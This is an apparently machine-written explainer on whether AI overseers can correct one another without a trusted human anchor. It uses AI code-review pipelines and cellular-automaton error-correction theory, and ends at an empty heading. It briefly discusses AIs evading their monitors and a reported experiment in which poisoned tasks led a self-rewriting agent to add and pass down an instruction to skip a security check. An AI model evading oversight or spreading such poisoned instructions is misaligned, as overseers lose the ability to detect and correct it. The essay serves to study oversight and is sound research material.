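# Can recursive AI oversight correct itself without a trusted human anchor?

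## Recursive AI oversight and the idea of a trusted anchor

In recursive AI oversight, AI systems judge the work of AI systems, including other AI judges, over several levels or several generations of models. An overseer is the person or system that does the judging, such as an engineer who reads a proposed change to a program, a model that grades another model's answer, or a second model that checks the grade. This is part of scalable oversight, a field of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger system. The central difficulty of recursive oversight is a regress, because any overseer can be wrong and so each one seems to need an overseer of its own.

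The most obvious reason to hand oversight to machines is the volume of work to review. Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the result.

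Agents are also fast. One change by Anthropic's programmers went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

Hiring more reviewers would help with the volume of work, but not with work that is too hard for them to judge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) call this a dependency trap, because people most want AI where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet they need human judgement to be confident that the AI is still reliable there. In one of their studies, people became more confident in answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, after researching them on the internet, even when the answers were wrong.

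When an AI takes over the reviewing, someone has to find out how often it is wrong. The reasons for not using people still apply, because the AI's verdicts are too numerous to read or too hard to judge. If a second AI checks those verdicts, someone then has to find out how often the second AI is wrong. The same problem carries over to later models, since each generation helps build and test the next.

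### How one laboratory does it

The developers of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, build it largely with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026), Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) describes the steps in reviewing a code change. Claude runs the tests, and an agent with no memory of the earlier work reads the change. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and only the findings that survive the vote reach the author. A classifier also reads the change and decides how many approvals it needs, which may be none. The voters oversee the searchers, the searchers oversee the author, and all of them are Claude. Anthropic also uses AI graders. For *When AI builds itself*, a Claude judge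 decided which coding sessions had succeeded, and the company used those verdicts to chart its models' progress.

The results look good but limited. According to paddo's summary, the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. Anthropic also estimated that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service and missed the rest.

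The blogger paddo worries that the reviewers are too alike. In 51 cases in paddo's own logs, a different model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug that Claude had missed. Another review by anyone tends to find something, so the count alone doesn't show how much using a different model helped, as opposed to reviewing the change again.

### Ground truth, errors and anchors

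Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone in the system can see it. If a code change opens a security hole, the hole exists from the day the change is merged, even if nobody discovers it for a year.

Overseers make random and systematic errors, which need different remedies. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, as when an inattentive reviewer overlooks one slip in twenty. Asking again, or taking the majority of several answers, tends to remove them. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of question, so asking again returns the same wrong answer. For example, if a reviewer never learnt that a certain command is unsafe, every copy of that reviewer will make the same mistake.

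An anchor is a source of correctness that the oversight system does not produce. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly this sense in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Their anchor is the point where outside reference information or judgement enters an autonomous system, and they argue that the authority behind it must be human. There are four main kinds of anchor, and the Claude Code pipeline has something close to each.

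A trusted base overseer is a person or system whose judgements the rest of the structure extends or imitates. Engineers who use Anthropic's reviewer can give each finding a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the reviewer.

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The prover may lie, but the theory assumes an honest verifier, meaning one that follows the rules. The closest equivalent in a software pipeline is the server that developers trust to run the required tests properly and block the merge when they fail.

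An outcome signal is a real-world result, such as an experimental finding or a passed test, that shows whether a judgement was right. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a search for the least human review time that does not increase reverted changes or incidents. Failures in live use are therefore part of the evidence for whether the review was adequate.

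A fixed specification is a written standard that the overseers apply but do not choose. In Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. The software reads the copy of this file on the main branch, so a pending change cannot loosen the rules for its own approval.

Some checks are only partly independent of the model. When Claude writes both a program and its test, running the test gives evidence from outside the model, but the choice of what to test is another judgement by the same model.

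An anchor, as defined here, can be wrong. The engineer with the thumbs-up button may be tired, and the specification may ask for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. An anchor may act only at the start, as when people write a specification and then leave the machines to follow it, or throughout, as incidents and ratings do. Li and colleagues note that where a computer can check every output against a specification, the need for anchors during operation can almost disappear, and the responsibility shifts to whoever wrote the specification.

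### Reliability without correction

Take a chain of n steps in which nothing ever repairs a mistake: one overseer vouches for the next, which vouches for the one after it. Let each step be right with probability p, given that every earlier step was right. Then

P(all n steps right) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

The steps don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on the earlier steps. If p is only a lower limit for each step, pⁿ is a lower limit for the chain.

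If each overseer is right with probability p = 0.99, a chain of n = 100 overseers has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. That chance falls below 50% at the 69th step. Better overseers only delay the decline. At p = 0.999, the chance falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. As a rule of thumb, it reaches 37% after about 1/(1 − p) steps.

Regular correction makes a long chain much more reliable, even when the corrector is fallible. Li and colleagues give an example with p = 0.95 and 100 steps, where the uncorrected chain has a 0.6% chance of finishing without an error. They place an anchor after every 13 steps and at the end, and assume that it repairs a wrong state 99% of the time and leaves a correct one unchanged. A run of 13 steps is error-free with probability 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. The anchor repairs 99% of the remaining runs, so each checkpoint ends in a correct state with probability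 of at least 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.99, or about 0.995. The chance that any of the eight checkpoints ends in a wrong state is therefore at most 3.8%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the 99%, which has to hold for the errors the anchor actually encounters. If the overseers make a systematic error that the anchor shares, the anchor's record on other errors won't help it catch that one.

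### Keeping, acquiring and knowing reliability

Whether a system of overseers could do this repair work itself, with an anchor only at the start or with none at all, depends on which of three things we require of it.

Recursive AI oversight might only have to keep the reliability it already has. A system is self-correcting if it removes new errors fast enough to stay close to its current state. Some cellular automata, grids of simple cells that all follow one update rule, do this even though every cell is faulty. They are the best reason to think overseers might do it too.

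Acquiring reliability from a bad start is harder. A system is self-stabilizing if it reaches a correct state from any starting state. For example, a hundred computers might each hold a copy of a document and regularly overwrite it with the majority version. If ninety start with the true text, stray corruption soon disappears and the text can last for years, so the network is self-correcting. But it is not self-stabilizing, because if ninety start with a forgery, the same procedure replaces the ten true copies just as quickly.

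Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe a similar result with AI agents. Roesner and Kohno experimented on an AI that rewrites both another agent and its own rewriting procedure. Poisoned benchmark tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

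A system might be reliable without anyone inside it being able to tell. In the network of documents, both histories end with a hundred matching copies, so the copies can't show which history occurred. Li and colleagues make the general argument that if one run of a system keeps to its goal and another drifts, but both leave identical internal records, a monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one. Adding monitors that read the same record does not help. They give the example of a bibliography entry that looks complete but could refer to a real paper or an invented one, which only a search of the literature can determine. The argument applies only where different cases can look identical to the monitor. It does not apply to a computer checking a formal proof against fixed axioms, because the proof and axioms contain all the information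 it needs.

### The Godzilla dispute

John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) bluntly criticizes the whole approach. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who compared using software to fix hardware errors to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan. Wentworth applies the comparison to several well-known proposals: one AI overseeing another, two AIs debating, and a partly aligned AI helping to design its successor.

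Every plan meets unforeseen problems, and a sound plan recovers because someone notices them and steps in. People use an AI overseer because they cannot notice the relevant problems without it, so when the overseer fails, nobody is left to notice them. The same difficulty arises with successor models, because anyone with a better test for misalignment in the new model would already have run it on the old one.

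Engineers in the comments replied that the joke is false about computers. Storage systems use checksums and redundant disks to survive constant hardware failure. Watchdog circuits restart frozen processors. Safety-critical systems run the same program on three machines and act only when all three agree. One commenter multiplied the probabilities: if an AI fails with probability a, and its monitor misses the failure with probability b, the system fails with probability ab. With a at 1 in 100 and b at 1 in 10, that is 1 in 1,000. The monitor can be far from perfect, and if it can only switch the other system off, it can do little damage itself.

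The multiplication holds only if b is the chance of missing the failures that occur. A monitor that always misses those failures has b = 1 and adds nothing. Another commenter made the same point, noting that disks from one batch fail together, that checksums catch random bit flips but not deliberate tampering, and that voting assumes honest voters. An AI that evades its monitors is a security problem rather than a reliability engineering problem. Wentworth's own answer was that storage engineers can rely on Shannon's information theory and Hamming's error-correcting codes, and that alignment has no foundation as solid.

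Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, adds that reliability engineers know exactly what their device should do in every situation they care about, but nobody can write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. A commenter replied that a data centre full of AIs, 99.9% of them aligned, looks more like the familiar task of building reliable institutions from unreliable people. The commenter conceded that this raises the old problem of who watches the watchmen.

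The engineers are right that fallible parts can make a safer whole, and Wentworth narrowed the claim in the discussion, saying that the main target was plans in which one AI saving people from another is the *primary* mechanism. But the engineers' examples all have an anchor built in at the design stage. A checksum is used to check data against what somebody originally wrote, whether or not that was true. A watchdog waits for a fixed signal that the system is still running, and the three voting machines run a program that people specified. These examples are good evidence that a system can stay reliable, but very little evidence about how it could become reliable in the first place.

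A commenter in the thread suggested starting with an ordinary Tokyo policeman and letting each generation create a slightly stronger successor that still does what its predecessor wants. The reply described a hundred creatures on a smooth scale from policeman to Godzilla, each trying to restrain the next, and called this a way to make sure that something goes wrong. If each link in such a chain has a 99% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 37% chance. The commenter responded that many interlinked chains could survive a single broken link. That works if the neighbours of a broken link can detect the break and repair it faster than new links break, and if the links do not all break at once.

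## How Toom's and Gács's automata correct their own errors

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how reliable repairers must be when they are as faulty as the parts they repair. Andrei Toom and Peter Gács later found grids of identical faulty cells that repair one another.

### Von Neumann's majority gate

Von Neumann's repairer is a majority gate. It takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs whichever value appears at least twice. Suppose each input is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, and the gate itself outputs the opposite of the true majority with probability e. At least two of the three inputs are wrong with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³, which is 3a² − 2a³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

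P(output wrong) = e + (1 − 2e)(3a² − 2a³).

If the inputs are wrong 10% of the time and the gate fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. Feeding three such independent outputs into another gate reduces the error to 1.4%, and a third layer reduces it to 1.1%. With more layers, the error levels off at about 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because nothing checks the last gate, but it doesn't grow as layers are added, whereas the error in a chain with no correction does.

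The gate helps only if its output is wrong less often than its inputs for some input error rate a below 1/2. The curve of output error against a passes through the point where both equal 1/2, since the majority of three fair coin flips is itself a fair coin flip. The curve is convex to the left of that point, so it dips below the diagonal, where output and input error are equal, only if it is steeper than the diagonal at a = 1/2. Its slope there is 1.5 × (1 − 2e), which exceeds 1 exactly when e is below 1/6, the gate's fault threshold. Above that threshold, voting makes errors more frequent. For example, with a and e both at 20%, the output is wrong 26% of the time.

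Von Neumann proved that whole computations, with layers of correction between the layers of ordinary gates, stay reliable when e is below 0.0073. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller showed in 1991 that the true limit for three-input gates is 1/6, at least in formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

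1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. That gives 1/6 (17%) for three inputs, 7/30 (23%) for five and 19/70 (27%) for seven, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, obtains the same numbers for majority gates from the slope at 1/2. Evans and Schulman's result is stronger, because it rules out every other kind of k-input gate as well: above the threshold, no formula built from them can compute reliably.

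All of this assumes that the inputs fail independently and that the wiring never fails. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, points out that von Neumann's circuits need an intricate pattern of connections, which the theory has to treat as immune to error. In a code review pipeline, the counterpart of this wiring is the software that sends each change to its reviewers and counts their votes.

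### Toom's rule

A cellular automaton has almost no wiring to protect. It is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every tick, the same rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of a few neighbours. In a noisy automaton, each cell sometimes breaks the rule. A cell that follows the rule can also end up in the wrong state because its neighbours were wrong.

The simplest job for such a grid is to store one bit. The cells all start at 0 or all start at 1, and the grid has kept the bit if someone could still tell which much later. In a large enough grid that starts at 0, noise will eventually produce a big island of 1s, and the rule has to remove it before it spreads.

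A majority vote among a cell and its four nearest neighbours corrects errors poorly, as Gács (2023) explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*. Without noise, a square island of 1s surrounded by 0s never shrinks, because even a corner cell has two neighbours inside the square, which with its own vote makes three out of five. Noise that produces 0s and 1s equally often does wear the island down, but an island n cells across takes about n² steps to disappear, so its edges retreat at a speed of roughly 1/n. Gács and Reif (1988), in *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array*, compare the effect to surface pressure, which depends on how curved a surface is. A large island has nearly flat edges, so little pushes them back. If faults produce 1s even slightly more often than 0s, this bias also pushes the edges outward at a small but constant speed. Above a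 certain island size, that speed exceeds the speed of retreat, and the island grows.

Toom's rule uses fewer neighbours. Each cell takes the majority of itself, the cell to its north and the cell to its east.

A 3 × 3 square of 1s surrounded by 0s disappears in five steps. At the first step, the cell at the north-east corner has 0s to its north and east, so it is outvoted and becomes 0. Every other cell in the square has a 1 to its north or east, which with its own 1 makes a majority, so it stays at 1. The surrounding 0s don't change, because none of them has 1s both to the north and to the east. At the second step, the two cells beside the missing corner have 0s to their north and east, so they become 0 too. The square loses one diagonal per step, so a square n cells across disappears in 2n − 1 steps.

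The same thing happens to an island of any shape. The island fits inside a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the south-west, and the triangle's long side moves inward by one cell per step. This speed does not depend on the island's size. Biased noise slows the retreat by a small constant amount but can't reverse it if faults are rare enough. Gács shows a simulation in which an island keeps shrinking even though 4% of updates are faulty and every fault produces a 1.

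### Toom's theorem and its condition on faults

New faults keep arriving while the old island shrinks, and some land next to it, so the picture of a shrinking triangle is not a proof. Toom's stability theorem deals with this for monotone two-state rules, a large class in which changing inputs from 0 to 1 can never change the output from 1 to 0. Toom called a rule an eroder if, without noise, it removes every finite island of 1s surrounded by 0s.

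The theorem requires that, for any given set of k space-time points (each point is one cell at one moment), the probability that all of them are faulty is at most e to the power k. With e = 0.01, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000 that any two given points are both faulty, and at most 1 in 10 billion that any five given points are all faulty.

Independent faults with probability e satisfy the condition. It also allows faults to be more common in some places than in others, to all push towards the same state, and to depend on one another to some extent. Even a rare event breaks the condition if it causes faults across a whole region at once.

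Toom proved that if an eroder starts with every cell at 0, the probability that any given cell is wrong at any time stays below a limit that depends only on e and shrinks to zero as e does. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli (2025), in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours*, state the other half of the theorem, that if a monotone rule is not an eroder, arbitrarily weak noise is enough to make it lose the starting state completely. To store a bit, a rule must also remove islands of 0s surrounded by 1s. Toom's rule removes both kinds of island because it treats the two states alike.

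The proof works backwards from a wrong cell. Past faults must have made the cell wrong, and Toom found a way to draw a diagram linking it to those faults. For some constant c, there are at most cᵏ possible diagrams with k faults. By the condition on faults, each of these is present with probability at most eᵏ. The chance that the cell is wrong is therefore at most ce + (ce)² + (ce)³ + …, which is small when e is much smaller than 1/c. If faults clustered more than the condition allows, the later terms would be too large and the argument would fail.

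Because c is large, the guaranteed threshold is tiny. Swart and colleagues proved that Toom's rule tolerates a noise level of at least 1 in 12,000, up from their earlier bound of about 1 in 10 billion. Based on simulations, Gács puts the limit at about 0.06, and Swart and colleagues estimate 0.053, more than 600 times their proven bound.

The method that stores one bit can also protect a whole computation. Gács and Reif start with any one-dimensional automaton, which can be a general-purpose computer, and replace each cell with a flat sheet of copies. At every step, Toom's rule first repairs each sheet, and then the original rule acts across the sheets. The resulting three-dimensional machine runs as fast as the original. For a computation that uses K cells for T steps, the number of copies per cell grows only slightly faster than the square of log(KT).

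### Other rules, and doing without a shared clock

For decades Toom's rule was nearly the only simple example of a robust memory, but such memories now look fairly common. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved that a rule that takes a majority vote over some of the nine cells in a 3 × 3 block is a robust memory exactly when the set of voting cells looks different after a half-turn. If the set looks the same, a straight border between 0s and 1s cannot move. Turning the grid halfway round and swapping 0s with 1s leaves both the border and the rule unchanged, so a rule that pushed the border one way would also have to push it the other way.

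To find other kinds of rules, they also trained small neural networks to erase large patches of errors under noise, then converted each network into a fixed rule. Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced robust memories, and none of the 37 was a majority vote. Most of the failures behaved much like a symmetric vote.

In *Squeezing codes*, Lake and Ro (2025) designed a different family of rules. In one of them, 1s spread to the east and west while 0s spread to the north and south. An island of 0s therefore grows taller and narrower until its width reaches zero, and an island of 1s grows wider and flatter until it disappears. The repair can make an error larger before removing it, whereas the triangle in Toom's rule never grows.

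Most of these proofs assume that all cells update at the same instant. Lake and Ro note that this requires a clock that never fails and that every cell can read at once, which is a perfect component in a system that was supposed to have none. The assumption also doesn't fit AI reviewers, which don't all act at the same time.

Removing the clock reduces the noise that the rule just described can tolerate from about 15% to about 3%. Another rule in the same family works with a clock but fails completely when cells update at random times. The edge of an island becomes disordered, and the disorder spreads across the grid even if no cell ever breaks the rule. But all 37 of the trained rules kept working without a clock, although Pajouheshgar and colleagues had trained them only with one.

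Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule still works without a clock. Lake and Ro had only simulations showing the same for the first squeezing rule, and Chakraborty and Lee proved it in November 2026 in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*. They group the cells into large blocks and the updates into long periods, and count a block as bad if it contains even one wrong cell. Over a long enough period, the random order of updates mostly averages out, and the blocks behave like the cells of an eroder with a clock. The exceptions are rare and spread out enough to satisfy the k-point condition, so Toom's theorem applies to the blocks. The proof also allows the two kinds of update to have different rates, as long as neither is more than about 1.6 times as frequent as the other.

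### Gács's hierarchy

None of these simple rules works in one dimension, where the cells form a single line. A cell at the end of an island has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby shows which side is the island. If each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, the ends of a long island wander at random under noise. Many researchers believed the positive rates conjecture, which says that every noisy one-dimensional automaton eventually loses all trace of its starting state.

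Gács refuted the positive rates conjecture in 1986, building on an outline by Georgii Kurdyumov. In his construction, the cells form blocks, and each block takes many steps to simulate one step of one cell in a second automaton. The block collects information from neighbouring blocks, computes the simulated cell's next state, and stores the result in a redundant code that survives a small amount of damage. The cells of the second automaton also form blocks, which simulate a third automaton, and so on.

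Each automaton in the series is more reliable than the one below. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2018, revised from a 2001 paper), Gács explains that a block can absorb one small burst of damage during its working period. The cell it simulates fails only if damage strikes, in effect, twice. If the error rate on one level is e, the rates on the next three are therefore roughly e², e⁴ and e⁸.

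The squared error rate is multiplied by a constant, which sets the threshold. If a fault could occur at K places during the working period, there are about K²/2 pairs of places, so an error rate of e becomes about K²e²/2 on the next level. This is lower than e only if e is below 2/K². With K = 100 on every level, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. An error rate of 1 in a million then becomes 1 in 200 million on the next level and 1 in 8 trillion on the one after that.

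Faults can also damage the blocks themselves. Boris Tsirelson had earlier designed a one-dimensional memory with a hierarchy, but its parts changed roles according to a fixed plan that errors could not affect. In Gács's automaton, every cell follows the same rule, and only a cell's own state records its place in the block, so a fault can change that record. A large burst of faults can leave a stretch of cells that belong to no block, or to pieces of several blocks.

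The rule therefore has to repair the organization while the organization is correcting the data. Incomplete pieces of blocks destroy themselves, and neighbouring blocks grow new cells into the gap. Soon after any damage, the cells form proper blocks again. Gács calls this self-stabilization, but it restores the structure of the blocks, not necessarily the information in them. The program that the blocks run is safer than both the structure and the information because it is part of the rule, which faults do not change.

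The later version needs no shared clock. It can also start with every cell in the same state and build the hierarchy by itself.

Gács's automaton is the closest the mathematics comes to overseers who oversee other overseers, and Gács remarked in 1986 that some of its principles seem to belong to biological or social organization. It is also the hardest of these systems to learn from. Lake and Ro note that it is so complicated that even simulating it has been too daunting, so the only evidence that it works is the proof.

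Lowering the noise can make such a system less reliable. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (Marsan, Sablik and Törmä, 2025) adds a second layer to Gács's automaton. Each cell in this layer counts up to a fixed number and starts again, and whenever it restarts, it wipes the cell beneath it. Faults occasionally create a signal that travels along the line and sets all the counters it passes to the same value. When faults are very rare, these signals travel far, so long stretches of counters restart together and wipe everything beneath them at once, and the automaton loses its memory. At a somewhat higher noise level, other faults keep the counters out of step, so the wipes are scattered and Gács's automaton can repair them. The example shows that errors a system could repair if they were scattered can destroy its memory when they happen together.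 But Marsan and colleagues built it for this purpose, and nothing suggests that ordinary systems behave this way.

### How long the memory lasts, and which faults it survives

Only an infinite grid can keep a bit forever. In a finite grid, there is always some chance that enough cells fail together to flip the stored bit, and given enough time they will. Gács showed that n unreliable cells cannot keep even one bit for longer than a time exponential in n.

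A lifetime that grows exponentially with the width of the grid is usually long enough. Lake and Ro find that the lifetime of their memories on an L × L grid grows roughly like (p_c/p) to the power αL, where p is the noise level, p_c is the threshold and α is a constant. The exponent contains L because the smallest error that destroys the memory is a strip of wrong cells right across the grid. If the noise is a fifth of the threshold and α is 1, making the grid ten cells wider multiplies the lifetime by almost ten million. Above the threshold, the lifetime does not depend on the size of the grid.

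The repair also has to be continuous. Gács considers the alternative of running two computers side by side and comparing their results from time to time. This fails in a long computation because both computers will almost certainly make errors between comparisons.

The other limit is that faults must be transient. A transient fault changes a cell's state but not its rule, so the cell follows the rule again at the next step. Gács wrote in 1986 that permanent faults may matter more in practice, but that nobody had studied them in the same generality. For an AI overseer, overlooking a bug in one review is a transient fault. The standing instruction to skip a security check, which later agents inherited in Roesner and Kohno's experiment, is closer to a change of rule, and these theorems do not show how to repair it.

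In one of the newer results, Pajouheshgar and colleagues tested what happens when the rule itself is wrong. A rule on a 3 × 3 block is a table of 512 entries, one for each pattern of 0s and 1s. They flipped entries at random, which gives every cell the same permanent defect. For three of their rules, it took about 50 flips or more to bring the chance of removing both kinds of island below 50%. They ran the test without noise. Because the flips were random, the test also doesn't show how few would be enough if someone chose them to do damage.

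## Why self-correction preserves whichever state it starts in

Toom proved that a grid which starts with every cell at 0 stays close to all 0. Suppose each cell records an answer to the same yes-or-no question, and 0 is the correct answer. Most cells then stay correct, even though every cell is unreliable. But the proof doesn't depend on 0 being correct, so it also shows that a grid which starts with every cell wrong stays mostly wrong.

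### The symmetry argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Toom's rule treats 0 and 1 alike. If a cell and its two neighbours all swap 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, their majority swaps too.
2. The condition on faults also treats 0 and 1 alike. It limits how often faults occur, but not which value they produce.
3. If faults are rare enough, a grid that starts with every cell at 0 stays mostly at 0.
4. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the proof shows that, under the same limit on faults, a grid that starts with every cell at 1 stays mostly at 1.

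If 1 is the wrong answer, the grid preserves it. When a fault happens to set a cell to the correct value, the cell's neighbours outvote it. A 3 × 3 square of correct cells disappears in five steps, just as a square of errors would.

Chakraborty and Lee use the same argument for rules without a shared clock, and note that both states survive weak noise even if the faults favour one of them. They contrast this with the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, where even a weak outside field selects one of the two states. A magnet is therefore a worse memory than Toom's rule, but a steady weak push towards the truth would eventually correct it. Under Toom's rule, rare faults that favour the truth do not correct a grid that starts wrong, although a strong enough push does. *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026) describes simulations in which the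 final state depends on whether an opposing field is strong enough to overcome Toom's rule.

Exact symmetry between 0 and 1 makes the argument shorter, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Lake and Ro mention another of Toom's rules that lacks this symmetry and can still store either value. Any rule that can store either value will store the wrong one if the system starts with it.

### Two stable error rates

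Von Neumann's majority gate is a numerical example of this. Each gate outputs the value that most of its inputs share, so it reinforces the majority whether or not the majority is correct. If 10% of the inputs are wrong, three layers of gates that each fail 1% of the time reduce the error rate to 1.1%. If 90% of the inputs are wrong, the same three layers raise the error rate to 98.9%.

An error rate a stays the same from layer to layer if a = e + (1 − 2e)(3a² − 2a³), where e is the gate's own failure rate. One solution is a = 1/2. For e below 1/6 there are two more:

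a = 1/2 ± 1/2 × √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)).

With e = 0.01, these are about 0.010 and 0.990. Both are stable, meaning nearby error rates move towards them. The solution at 1/2 is unstable. Inputs that are wrong 49% of the time lead to an error rate below 2% after twelve layers, while inputs that are wrong 51% of the time lead to one above 98%.

No value of e gives a low stable error rate without also giving a high one. As e falls, the high rate moves closer to 100%, so more reliable gates don't help a system that starts with an error rate above 1/2; they preserve its wrong answers more reliably. As e rises to 1/6, the gate's fault threshold, the two stable rates meet at 1/2 and the gates can no longer preserve either answer.

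The formula assumes independent inputs, which neighbouring cells in a grid do not have. In *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2011) proved a similar result for Toom's rule without noise. They set each cell of an infinite grid to 1 independently with probability p. The grid goes to all 0s if p is below 1/2 and to all 1s if p is above 1/2. Above 1/2, the 0s form only finite islands, and Toom's rule erases every finite island. The rule can therefore recover from a start in which 49% of cells are wrong, provided the errors are scattered at random, but at 51% the whole grid becomes wrong.

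A grid can also grow in layers, which is closer to a series of AI models where each generation helps build the next. Gattinger, Boesl and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-resilient sequential circuits for generating quantum order*, simulated a three-dimensional block in which each new cell takes the majority value of three cells in the layer before. They set the first layer to all 0 or all 1 with equal probability. As long as fewer than about 10% of cells flipped by mistake, distant layers still agreed with one another, preserving the value that had been chosen at random for the first layer.

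### Why a memory cannot also find the truth

A noisy automaton is ergodic if the probability of seeing any given pattern approaches the same value over time, whatever state the automaton starts in. In a non-ergodic automaton, the starting state can affect those probabilities forever, so an automaton has to be non-ergodic to work as a memory.

Suppose an automaton reached the correct answer, 0, from every start. A grid that started at 1 would then become indistinguishable from one that started at 0, so the same rule could not also store the bit.

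The five-cell majority vote illustrates the trade-off. It is a poor memory because slightly biased faults make large islands grow, but if the bias happened to favour the truth, the same growth would let a grid that started in the wrong state recover.

The state of a finite grid eventually stops depending on how it started, so a grid that starts wrong will not stay wrong forever. By then, if faults produce 0s and 1s equally often, the grid is as likely to be wrong as right, even if it started right.

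### Gács's self-organization still needs a message

Gács's one-dimensional automaton also depends on its starting state, even though it can start with every cell in the same state and build its hierarchy of blocks by itself. That shared state already contains the message. Gács proved that if every cell starts with the same short string, each cell is very likely to output that string later, and this holds for any string of the chosen length.

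In the proof, each cell has a field called its colour, which holds the message. A block of cells of one colour simulates a cell of the same colour on the next level. Gács writes the proof for blue and remarks that it holds for every colour. The automaton builds the organization that protects a message, but it has no mechanism for selecting the right one.

Even the organization of cells into blocks can be wrong in ways that no cell can detect. Suppose damage erases two neighbouring blocks and puts one new block in the middle of the gap. Every cell inside the new block is consistent with its neighbours, and a cell at the boundary cannot determine whether it belongs to an old, correct block or a new, wrong one. Because the displaced block can be removed only if it takes part in the removal, Gács "legalizes" such arrangements by giving it rules to follow like any other block.

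### Dijkstra's self-stabilizing systems

Computer scientists have built systems that recover from any starting state. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, called a system self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves. The comparable systems he knew of usually stayed in an illegitimate state forever once an error put them there.

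One of Dijkstra's designs is a ring of machines that must take turns, for instance to use a shared resource. Each machine holds a whole number from 0 to K − 1, where K is at least the number of machines. One machine, called the bottom machine, may move when its number equals its left neighbour's. It moves by adding 1 to its number, going back to 0 after K − 1. Any other machine may move when its number differs from its left neighbour's, and it moves by copying that neighbour's number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move.

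For example, suppose four machines in a ring hold 0, 2, 1 and 3, starting with the bottom machine. Each machine's left neighbour is the one listed before it, and the bottom machine's is the last. The bottom machine can't move, because 0 differs from 3, but the other three can. If the second machine moves and then the third, the numbers become 0, 0, 0 and 3. Now only the last machine can move, and from then on the machines move one at a time, in order around the ring.

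This works from any starting state because only the bottom machine creates new numbers. It eventually reaches a number that no other machine holds, and by the time that number has travelled all the way round, every machine has copied it.

The ring recovers a pattern that the machines can detect by comparing their numbers with their neighbours'. It does not recover a lost answer, because four 0s are as legitimate as four 3s. Dijkstra also required that the system be able to move from any legitimate state to any other.

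In *Self-stabilisation of Cellular Automata on Tilings* (2021), Fatès, Taati and Marcovici apply Dijkstra's idea to cellular automata. They define legal states by local constraints, such as "neighbouring cells must have different colours", and look for rules that return to a legal state after any finite disturbance. In these terms, Toom's rule is self-stabilizing for the constraint "neighbouring cells must agree". All 0 and all 1 both satisfy that constraint, so the rule restores agreement whether or not the shared value is correct.

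Dijkstra's ring also depends on its designer. Dijkstra wrote that the crucial discovery was that the machines could not all be identical, and that the bottom machine has to follow a different rule. The program must also stay intact, because self-stabilizing algorithms can recover from any corruption of a computer's working memory but not of its read-only memory, which holds the program, according to *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016). The program and the choice of which states count as legitimate together form a fixed specification, which is one kind of anchor.

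### Asymmetric rules

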